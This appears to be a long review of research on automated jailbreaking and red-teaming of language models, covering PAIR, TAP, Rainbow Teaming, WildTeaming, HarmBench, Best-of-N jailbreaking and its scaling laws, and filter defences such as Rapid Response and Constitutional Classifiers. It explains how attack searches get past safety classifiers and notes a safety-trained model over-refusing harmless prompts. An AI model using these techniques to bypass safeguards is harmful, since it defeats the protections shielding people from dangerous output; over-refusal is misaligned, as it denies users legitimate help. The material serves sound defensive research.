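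Adding a safety filter sometimes made an attack take more queries without stopping it. With Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier, behind GPT-4o, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests but needed 50 queries instead of 16. With GPT-4, the filter made little difference to the success rate or the number of queries.

Newer methods still build on TAP. One is *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which describes TAP as a beam search, a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

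### Why a search settles on one attack

PAIR and TAP stop when they find one jailbreak for a request. A company that wants to repair its chatbot needs to know about the others too. Running a search for longer may not reveal them, as DeepMind's earlier question generator had shown by repeatedly producing questions about being invisible.

Suppose attack A works 90% of the time and attack B 80% of the time. A program that uses each of them half the time gets an average reward of 0.85, and every shift towards A raises the average, so training pushes the program to use A alone. If B worked as well as A, using both would bring no more reward than using only one.

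Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, first tried making the attacker's output more random. This helped only a little, since a random program can still repeat what it has already tried. They then added a reward for novelty, which requires a memory of past attempts. In simplified form, the attacker's reward for a prompt *x* that draws a reply *y* became

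*R*(*y*) − *βD*(*x*) + *λ*₀*H*(*x*) + *λ*₁*B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*B*₂(*x*).

*R* is the judge's score, *D* is a penalty for drifting away from natural language, and *H* rewards randomness. The two *B* terms are higher when the prompt is less like earlier ones. *B*₁ compares sequences of words, while *B*₂ compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each time the program repeats an attack, the total reward for that attack falls, and eventually a new attack gets a higher reward.

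With this reward, an attacker model with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew "toxic" replies from Llama 2, which had produced none in Meta's own test. But the replies that Hong and colleagues print as examples look harmless. In one, the chatbot explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gave that reply a 94% chance of being toxic. The classifier was therefore wrong about at least some of the 196. A reward for novelty can make this problem worse, because it pushes the attacker to find new ways to fool the classifier as well as the target.

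*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports another limit. Rewards based on past prompts increase variety at first, but the effect weakens as training goes on.

### A grid of attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta, University College London and Oxford, builds variety into the search with a grid that crosses ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

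In each round, the program picks a prompt from anywhere in the grid and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the chosen cell's kind of harm and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program fills the cell with whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

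A success in one cell can therefore lead to successes in others. Versions of the program that started from scratch each time, or made changes only within a cell, did worse. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked.

That percentage counts any unsafe reply. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried 100 specific harmful requests on Llama 2, with ten prompts for each. One judge counted 8 successes among the 1,000 prompts and another counted 66. PAIR did worse under both judges, with 1 and 14 successes from 2,000 prompts. The judges therefore agreed that the grid beat PAIR, but their estimates of its success rate differed about eightfold.

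A full grid can also contain less variety than it appears to. When the researchers turned off the check for similar prompts, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and the overlap in wording nearly doubled, because the program copied its most effective prompts into many cells.

In the same paper, Samvelyan and colleagues tested a fix. They filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2 and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. The success rate of the prompts in the other three fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded, which was still fewer than before the training. The first result alone would have made the problem look almost solved.

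### Rewarding a change of style

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model produce thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve those goals.

The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones. After the first attempt, it earns more for prompts that differ from those before. Plain embeddings are a poor guide to this difference, because they mix an attack's topic with its style. Two attacks can use the same trick on unrelated subjects and look very different. Beutel and colleagues therefore worked out which directions in the embedding reflect the goals and removed them. If *φ*(*p*) is the embedding of a prompt and *P* is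 the projection onto the goal directions, what remains is

*φ*ₛ(*p*) = *φ*(*p*) − *Pφ*(*p*),

and the reward for variety is one minus the similarity between the new prompt's *φ*ₛ and that of the most similar earlier attempt.

The researchers multiplied the reward for variety by the reward for success instead of averaging the two. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety averages 0.5, not far below the 0.6 average of an attack that scores 0.6 on both. Multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.36, so the attacker can't earn a high reward without variety.

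They tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation classifier decided which replies were unsafe.

| Attacker | Share of attacks that worked | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, given an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's method, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
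| OpenAI's method, several attempts, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The first two rows show the trade-off between variety and success. The untrained model's attacks were varied but almost useless, while the attacker rewarded only for success used essentially one kind of attack. OpenAI's full method had a success rate 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks covered a much wider range of styles. Results differed considerably between training runs, especially with curiosity rewards, and Beutel and colleagues noted that the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their measured variety.

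OpenAI's method had a more serious weakness. The full method's success rate dropped to 3% when the researchers counted only attacks that achieved their own goals. The attacker had mostly learned to provoke replies that the moderation classifier would flag, whatever the goal was. The method did better at hiding instructions in material that a chatbot reads from other sources. On that task, the only measure of success was whether the attack achieved its goal, and the full method reached 35%, compared with 2% for the untrained model.

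### When two attacks are really one

Chatbot users have also invented many attack tactics. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions searched two public collections of real conversations, whose users had not been hired to attack the chatbots. The researchers read about 200 prompts and identified 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to find these and new tactics in nearly 17,000 prompts, which produced a list of 105,438 uses. Grouping tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct ones.

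The real number of tactics may be much higher. Counted separately, the two collections gave 2,526 and 3,903 tactics. The sum is only 741 more than the combined total, so the collections had few tactics in common, and a third would probably add many more. But the count also depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one. The researchers set that threshold at an embedding similarity of 0.75, and a lower threshold would have produced a shorter list.

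Researchers have three main ways to decide whether two attacks are distinct, and each can mislead. Comparing the wording is simple, but replacing words with synonyms makes an old attack look new. Comparing embeddings can avoid that problem, but embeddings also depend on the topic. Grouping attacks by technique comes closest to what a defender needs, but someone has to decide how broad a technique is, and "role play" could be counted as one technique or fifty.

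For a company's purposes, two attacks are the same if one repair would stop both. For example, a template with 20 characters, 50 settings and 100 ways of phrasing the request would produce 100,000 prompts. If a search found a thousand of them, they could be reported as a thousand jailbreaks, but if they all rely on the model staying in character, they exploit a single weakness. This is why FAR.AI's later formula for the cost of a jailbreak discounts near-duplicates.

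Two hypothetical attackers each spend $20 on 1,000 prompts and find ten that work, so both have a success rate of 1% and a cost of $2 per success. The first attacker's successes all use role play, while the second's each use a different technique, one of which is role play. The company then trains a filter that recognises role play in any wording. This leaves the first attacker with no working prompts and the second with nine, at an average cost of $2.22 each. The company needs nine more repairs to block them.

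The gap widens if repairs sometimes fail. Suppose each repair has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. The first attacker then has a 20% chance of getting past the one repair, while the second has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of keeping at least one technique after ten repairs.

PAIR's results suggest that most of the successes in a real search can come from one technique. Chao and colleagues gave their attacker three kinds of instructions, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. Blocking it might not remove all 82, since the other instructions may work on some of the same requests, but a count of 88 jailbreaks overstates the number of weaknesses.

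WildTeaming introduced a measure that accounts for variety. Each method gets 30 attempts per request, and its score is the average of five rates, which are how often it finds at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five. A method that always finds exactly one distinct attack scores 20%. AutoDAN, a search that evolves prompts from human-written jailbreaks, succeeded on 89.3% of requests against Vicuna by the usual measure but scored 19.4% on this one.

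Their own program asks a language model to combine randomly chosen tactics from the list. With GPT-4, it barely beat PAIR at finding a single jailbreak (79.9% against 78.6%), but it led by more on the new measure (60.1% against 44.9%). The measure uses embeddings to distinguish attacks, so it may still count one technique several times. The researchers could not test GCG this way because 30 attacks on one request would have taken about 15 hours.

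They also used the tactics to create training data. A model trained on it became much harder to jailbreak, but when the safety data contained only harmful requests, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples reduced that to 1.6%.

### HarmBench and a common test

By early 2024 nobody could say with confidence which attack was strongest. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, with little overlap in the methods they compared. With the older scoring methods, changing how many tokens the target wrote could also change a success rate by up to 30%.

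Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, HarmBench, has 510 harmful requests, 400 in text and 110 that include an image. It fixes the length of replies and provides a classifier to judge them. They used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Within a family of models, size made no difference to vulnerability, which contradicts the impression from Anthropic's crowdworkers that larger models trained with reinforcement learning are harder to attack. Differences between families were large, so training seems to matter more than size.

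The field badly needed a common test, as the results for GCG against Llama 2 7B show. Its success rate was 31.8% on HarmBench and 2% in Chao and colleagues' main experiment, while Mehrotra and colleagues quote 54%. The studies used different requests and judges.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to defend a model by training it against GCG attacks that they kept updating during training. GCG's success rate against the trained model was only 5.9%. The model improved less against PAIR and TAP, whose attacks look very different from GCG's.

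HarmBench is still in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends it for repeated rounds of testing and safety training.

### How lenient judges inflated the results

HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to help, even when the answer is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safety separately from its ability. For an attacker, though, a wrong answer may be worthless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, therefore proposed a score that measures how useful the reply is:

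score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague reply scores close to zero even if it doesn't refuse.

The team had tried to reproduce a report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. To see how common this problem was, they paid five people to rate 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared their ratings with those of automatic judges. On average, a judge that only looked for standard refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high, and the judge from the original PAIR experiments scored them 0.15 too high. The HarmBench classifier and the new StrongREJECT judge were each off by about 0.01 on average.

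*A Coin Flip for Safety* later showed, with harder replies, that a judge whose average error is near zero can still be unreliable for some searches.

Souly and colleagues then tested 37 known jailbreaks on 313 requests. Most scored far below what their inventors had reported, partly because many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. PAIR was one of the few that remained effective. The best single method averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, but an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95. The true gain is probably smaller, because picking the highest score also favors scores that the judge mistakenly set too high. Variety still helps attackers as well as testers, because one method may work on a request where another fails.

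### What a 2026 comparison adds

These papers rarely reported how much money a search cost. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers compared three methods in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, presented at a Brazilian security conference in 2026. They tested each method on the same 18 HarmBench requests, with the same judge and the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. The methods were AttnGCG, a newer version of gradient search; GPTFuzzer, which rewrites a stock of human-written jailbreaks; and PAPILLON, which starts with no examples and tailors its prompts to each request.

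| Method | Requests that succeeded | Running time | Fees | Fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3.1 hours | $0.47 | about $0.03 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5.8 hours | $2.70 | about $0.68 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6.4 hours | – | – |

The fees cover only the outside model that wrote prompts and, for PAPILLON, helped judge replies. The target ran on the researchers' own hardware, so attacking a commercial chatbot would also mean paying for queries to it. GPTFuzzer needed 9,000 queries to the target, or 600 per success, many more than PAIR or TAP needed for most 2023 models.

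The final judge could examine many of GPTFuzzer's flagged replies for each request and needed to confirm only one, whereas AttnGCG had a single reply per request. The judge's false alarms therefore had more chances to raise GPTFuzzer's score. The gap of 15 to 4 between GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen, but the results cover just one small open model and contradict the original PAPILLON paper, in which PAPILLON did better.

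Martignago and colleagues attribute GPTFuzzer's low cost to trying each new prompt template on all 18 requests. A single expense can therefore produce many successes, while PAPILLON incurs a new expense for every request. This reuse could also make the low cost fragile, because fifteen successes may come from only a few templates, and a filter that recognised those templates could block most of the successes at once.

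## December 2024: what happens when an attacker tries many times

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer all try to write better prompts. Hughes, Price and colleagues showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that an attacker can often succeed without doing this. Their program takes one harmful request, randomly changes its letters and capitals, and sends the result to the chatbot. If a judge finds the reply harmless, the program goes back to the original request and makes new random changes, without using anything from the failed attempt. It repeats this until it succeeds or has made *N* attempts.

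Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 requests from HarmBench. They used GPT-4o to classify the replies and read every reply it flagged. They counted an attack as successful if the reply gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

| Share of 159 requests that succeeded | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost of 10,000 tries | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
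| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 | $2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 | $9 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 | $6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 | $11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 | $21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 | $43 |

The last column assumes that each cost covers all 159 requests, which Hughes and colleagues do not state. If each cost covered only one request, a single try on GPT-4o would have cost nearly 9 cents, far more than a short prompt, a reply and a verdict cost at the time. Hughes and colleagues also give a cost of about $9 for 100 tries on GPT-4o, or 11 cents per success. The $9 figure is probably too low, because it is exactly a hundredth of the cost of 10,000 tries. A search that drops each request once it succeeds should cost more in its early rounds, when most requests remain.

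Without any changes, a single try succeeded on 0.6% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the gain comes from repetition alone, because a chatbot's wording is partly random, so it may answer a request it usually refuses. Changing the requests adds to the gain. After 500 tries on three of the models, altered requests had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones. When the researchers sent successful prompts again, only about 30% of the new replies were harmful, so the program's successes had mostly come from lucky replies to particular prompts rather than from dependable jailbreaks.

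Repeated sampling may also explain some of the success of more elaborate attacks. *LIAR* (2024), which presents a competing method, attributes most of PAIR's success to it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats the number of samples as something the attacker can trade off against work on the prompt. Combining the two can make an attack more efficient. When Hughes and colleagues added a jailbreak prefix found by another method, they needed 28 times fewer tries to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

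### The power law

Let *S*(*N*) be the share of requests that succeed within *N* tries. For most models, Hughes and colleagues found that

−log *S*(*N*) ≈ *aN*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, and it gives a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. The larger *b* is, the more an attacker gains from extra tries. In a later analysis of the same data, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), the fitted values of *b* run from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Halving −log *S* therefore takes about 15 times as many tries on the first model and four times as many on the second.

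A tester can use the law to estimate the success rate of a large attack from a smaller one. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.2% of requests succeeded within 100 tries and 62.7% within 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.887 and 0.467, so making ten times as many tries multiplied the logarithm by 0.526. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 0.467 × 0.526 = 0.246, which corresponds to a success rate of 78.2%. The measured rate at 10,000 tries was 78.0%.

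Forecasting from fewer tries is riskier. GPT-4o's success rates at 50 and 100 tries, 41.8% and 49.4%, lead to a forecast of 84.2% at 10,000 tries, but the actual rate was 88.7%. The forecast leaves 15.8% of requests unbroken, 40% more than the actual 11.3%. Hughes and colleagues' own forecasts from 1,000 tries to 10,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average for text, and they were usually too low for the weaker models. One reason is that their procedure gave requests that had not yet succeeded no chance of success in later tries.

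Extending the line for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a million tries gives a success rate of 93%, but the experiment stopped at 10,000. The law also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a filter blocks every variation of some requests, the real curve will level off below 100%.

### Why the average rises slowly

For a single request, a power law is not what one would expect. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

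1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests do behave this way. The slower curve appears only when easy and hard requests are averaged together.

Suppose a third of the requests succeed once in 10 tries, a third once in 1,000 and a third once in 100,000. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every request instead had the average probability of success, about 3.4%.

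| Invented example: tries | Easy requests | Medium requests | Hard requests | Average | All requests equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% | 29% |
| 100 | about 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | about 100% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

After 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded on the easy requests, so further successes come from the medium ones and then the hard ones. By the *c*/*p* rule, a first success on a hard request costs 10,000 times as much as one on an easy request, so the average cost per success is a poor estimate of the cost for any particular request.

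Schaeffer and colleagues also worked out which mixtures of requests produce a power law. If the density of requests with a small success probability *p* is *Cp*^(*b*−1), the share still unbroken after many tries is

∫ (1 − *p*)^*N* *Cp*^(*b*−1) d*p* ≈ *C*Γ(*b*)*N*^(−*b*),

where Γ(*b*) is a constant that depends only on *b*. When few requests remain unbroken, that share is nearly equal to −log *S*(*N*), which gives the law that Hughes and colleagues observed. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the converse as well, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this pattern among the hardest requests.

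This explains an exception in the original data. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

### What the 2026 studies changed

If the mixture of easy and hard requests determines the curve, a tester can estimate the mixture and calculate the curve from it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. They try each request *n* times, fit the distribution to the number of successes, and use its parameter *α* to predict

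1 − *S*(*N*) ≈ (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

Their forecasts for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text did worse than a specialised attack model on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

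Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. In experiments with up to 10,000 variations of 400 requests, the exponent grew with the number of tries instead of staying constant. Biroli replaced the beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests. The new formula, fitted to at most 100 variations, predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within about 23%. Plain power-law forecasts were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

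Biroli also offers a reason why some curves seem to speed up at the end. A benchmark has a limited number of requests. Once attacks have probably succeeded on all but the hardest request, the rest of the curve depends on that request alone and becomes exponential. A larger benchmark would postpone this change. An apparent collapse in a model's defences after some number of tries may therefore reflect the size of the test set.

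These results come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial chatbot. Biroli cites providers' terms of service as one reason for not testing frontier models. The formula may also hold for those models, but researchers would have to measure its constants again.

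The constants also depend on the judge, so a forecast can accurately predict what a judge will flag and still be badly wrong about harm. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each request 100 times unchanged. The success rate was 100% when they searched the replies for keywords and 50% when a language model judged them.

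### Forecasting failures that a test has not found

A company also needs to know what will happen when many users send different requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed at Anthropic. An ordinary test records only whether each query drew a harmful reply, and it may find no failures. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's probability of drawing a harmful reply. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest rose predictably as the number of queries grew.

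Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, and it fits this power law to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In a hypothetical test, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^(−1.78), or one in 60, although no query in the small test came close to that.

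To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. That margin is wide, but without a forecast, a test with no failures would give little idea of the risk. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

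Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

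The forecasts can also help a red-teamer decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues compared using a cheap model to write attacks with using one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Following the forecasts led to the better choice in 63% of cases, only slightly more than the 54% from always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

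Small probabilities matter because popular chatbots handle billions of queries a day. Suppose a service receives one billion queries a day, one in 1,000 is a request for dangerous information, and one in 100,000 of those requests succeeds. The service then gives ten dangerous answers a day, yet a test with 1,000 such requests has a 99% chance of finding none. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their tests, so predictions for a service this large would extend the line further than they tested. Real attackers may also do better than their simulated ones, which did not adapt to refusals.

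### Making each try count for less

To keep the chance of a success within 10,000 tries below 1%, a company must hold the chance per try to about one in a million. It can also limit the number of tries or make them more expensive. Suppose a try costs 2 cents, a new account costs $5, and the company monitors accounts and bans each one after 50 tries. Replacing banned accounts adds 10 cents to each try, so 10,000 tries cost $1,200 instead of $200 and require 200 accounts.

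Query limits are less effective at stopping requests that succeed after only a few tries. In Hughes and colleagues' test, limiting attackers to 100 tries instead of 10,000 would have cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to 41%, so just over half of the requests that succeeded would still have done so.

A filter can be more effective if it treats all variations of a request alike, because the tries are then no longer independent. If it blocks the first version, it blocks the other 9,999 as well. Hughes and colleagues did not test the models with every available filter in place, and they switched off Gemini's optional one because an attacker would do the same. According to *LIAR*, a perplexity filter easily catches the scrambled prompts from Hughes and colleagues. It would not catch an ordinary request that someone sends repeatedly.

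Repeating a request can also get it past a filter whose decisions vary. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, on 100 harmful requests with 100 tries each. One defence, which asked the model to assess the request as part of writing its answer, stopped 99.8% of tries. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Yet the first defence let more requests through at least once, because its roughly 20 failures were spread over 12 requests while the classifier's 440 or so were concentrated on 10.

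Zhang and colleagues recommend screening each request in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The attacker then gains nothing from resending a blocked prompt, but can still look for a wording that the filter misjudges. Standardising the text first is not enough to prevent this, because all the scrambled variations remained distinct when the researchers removed differences in capitals and spacing. They did not measure how much delay or computing a separate check adds, or how many false positives it produces.

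## Late 2024 to early 2026: from patching single attacks to training filters on generated ones

Blocking one reported prompt leaves an attacker free to reword it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) still argued for repairing chatbots one report at a time. They had a language model write many variations on a single observed jailbreak, then retrained a safety filter on them so that it would recognise related attacks. Within months, researchers at Anthropic had trained filters mostly on generated examples, without waiting for reported attacks.

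### One attack, a thousand copies

Peng and colleagues were pessimistic about fixed defences because attackers had publicly broken even promising ones within hours of release, and a decade of similar work on image classifiers had brought little progress. They therefore asked how well a company could recover from an attack it had already seen.

To generate variations of an attack, they gave an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the strategy behind the jailbreak, then wrote a new prompt applying it to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some variations were poor because they lost the original trick or made a milder request. They mixed the variations with an equal number of harmless prompts and retrained Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's open classifier that screened prompts in their tests, on the mixture.

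Their benchmark covers six strategies. PAIR revises a prompt after each refusal, and Crescendo leads a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of a chatbot complying. Of the other three, one hides the request inside a task such as finishing a piece of code, one encodes it in a cipher, and one persuades the model to attach a warning to its answer instead of refusing. The researchers also prepared an altered version of each strategy, for example with a different cipher, to imitate an attacker who adapts after a patch. They tested GPT-4o and two small open models, using harmful requests that did not appear in the training data.

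| Defence | How it uses the observed attacks and their copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the classifier on them | Best against known and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match them | Strong against known attacks, much weaker against altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on their embeddings | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
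| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five most similar attacks before it decides | Lost less of its effect on altered attacks |
| Added reminder | A model writes a safety reminder to append to similar prompts | Sometimes better against altered attacks, but gained little from extra copies |

After one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of known attacks by 99.6% on average, a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of the altered attacks by 93.6%, a factor of more than 15. By the *c*/*p* rule, an attacker who had paid $2 per success would now pay over $480 with the old version of her attack and about $31 with the altered one, but she might still pay $2 if she switched to a seventh strategy.

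The copies accounted for much of this gain. When the researchers retrained the filter on the observed attacks alone, 12% of known and altered attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added 1,000 copies per strategy. Which model wrote the copies mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the remaining successes by about 40%, with uneven improvement across the models in between.

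All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system did. Peng and colleagues call the increase for the retrained filter minimal, but its harmless training prompts came from WildChat, the same collection of ChatGPT conversations they used to measure refusals. They suspected the filter had partly adapted to that collection, so the increase could be larger for prompts from other sources.

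The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody probed the retrained filter for a way around it, so the results don't show how well it would withstand attackers who adapt to it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company generates extra examples may be able to design attacks that exploit the method.

Even a very good repair can't prevent the harmful answers given before it takes effect. The benchmark assumes that a company can identify harmful answers by reviewing them after users receive them. If a new jailbreak gives attackers 500 harmful answers a day, and the company takes six days to notice and one day to retrain its filter, the attackers get 3,500 answers before the repair takes effect. Instant retraining would prevent only 500 of them. Companies can notice sooner by monitoring traffic and paying for reports, and in 2026 one developer retrained a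 classifier after a single report. The approach does little good when one answer can cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, which gives the company time to intervene.

### Raising the price of an attack

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) defends repeated repair on economic grounds. The Microsoft team had carried out more than 80 red-teaming operations by October 2024, and it considers it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. Computer security has the same problem, and defenders try to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

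Their main tool for this is the break-fix cycle, in which testers attack the system, engineers fix the failures, and the testers attack again until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models this way. Since a fix can introduce new weaknesses, Bullwinkel and colleagues think that continuously attacking and defending a system may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round would. They also released PyRIT, a free program that runs PAIR, TAP and other attacks in bulk, but they still rely on human experts to judge answers about medicine, hacking or weapons.

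In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that most models were still cheap to jailbreak, which they think explains why real attackers rarely used expensive methods. They hope to raise that cost, and they expect attacks on AI systems to be largely contained, as buffer overflows have been. Hackers widely exploited these memory errors in the early 2000s.

If a harmful answer is worth *V* to an attacker, she should stop when its expected cost, *c*/*p*, exceeds *V*. This rule works well for people who want money, such as a fraudster, who will abandon a jailbreak that costs more than the fraud earns. A group that wants a chemical weapon may spend everything it has, so the company has to raise the cost above what the group can afford. A universal jailbreak makes that harder because the group pays for one search and reuses the result on every question in the project.

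### Filters built from written rules

Anthropic's researchers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry. The researchers turn the list into a filter in four steps:

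1. A model without refusal training writes requests on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. A program translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several techniques.
4. The researchers train classifiers on the results, together with a large stock of ordinary harmless text.

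The input classifier checks the user's prompt and also blocks attempts to set up a secret code with the chatbot. After each token of the chatbot's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

The system cannot resume an answer after stopping it, so the highest estimate so far is what matters. But training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token at a time. Let *z*ₜ be the classifier's raw score after token *t*, and let *σ* convert a score into a probability. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier with the estimate

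(1 − *ω*)*σ*(*z*ₜ) + *ω* max{*σ*(*z*₁), …, *σ*(*z*ₜ)}.

*ω* started at 0, so that every token counted, and gradually rose to 1. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 1.17% of cases revealed harmful information before the system stopped the answer.

The list of permitted topics was as important as the list of forbidden ones. Adding examples of harmless content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, because they could then distinguish harmful from harmless content more precisely and block more attacks without refusing more ordinary questions. More training data, larger classifiers and a wider range of rewriting techniques also helped.

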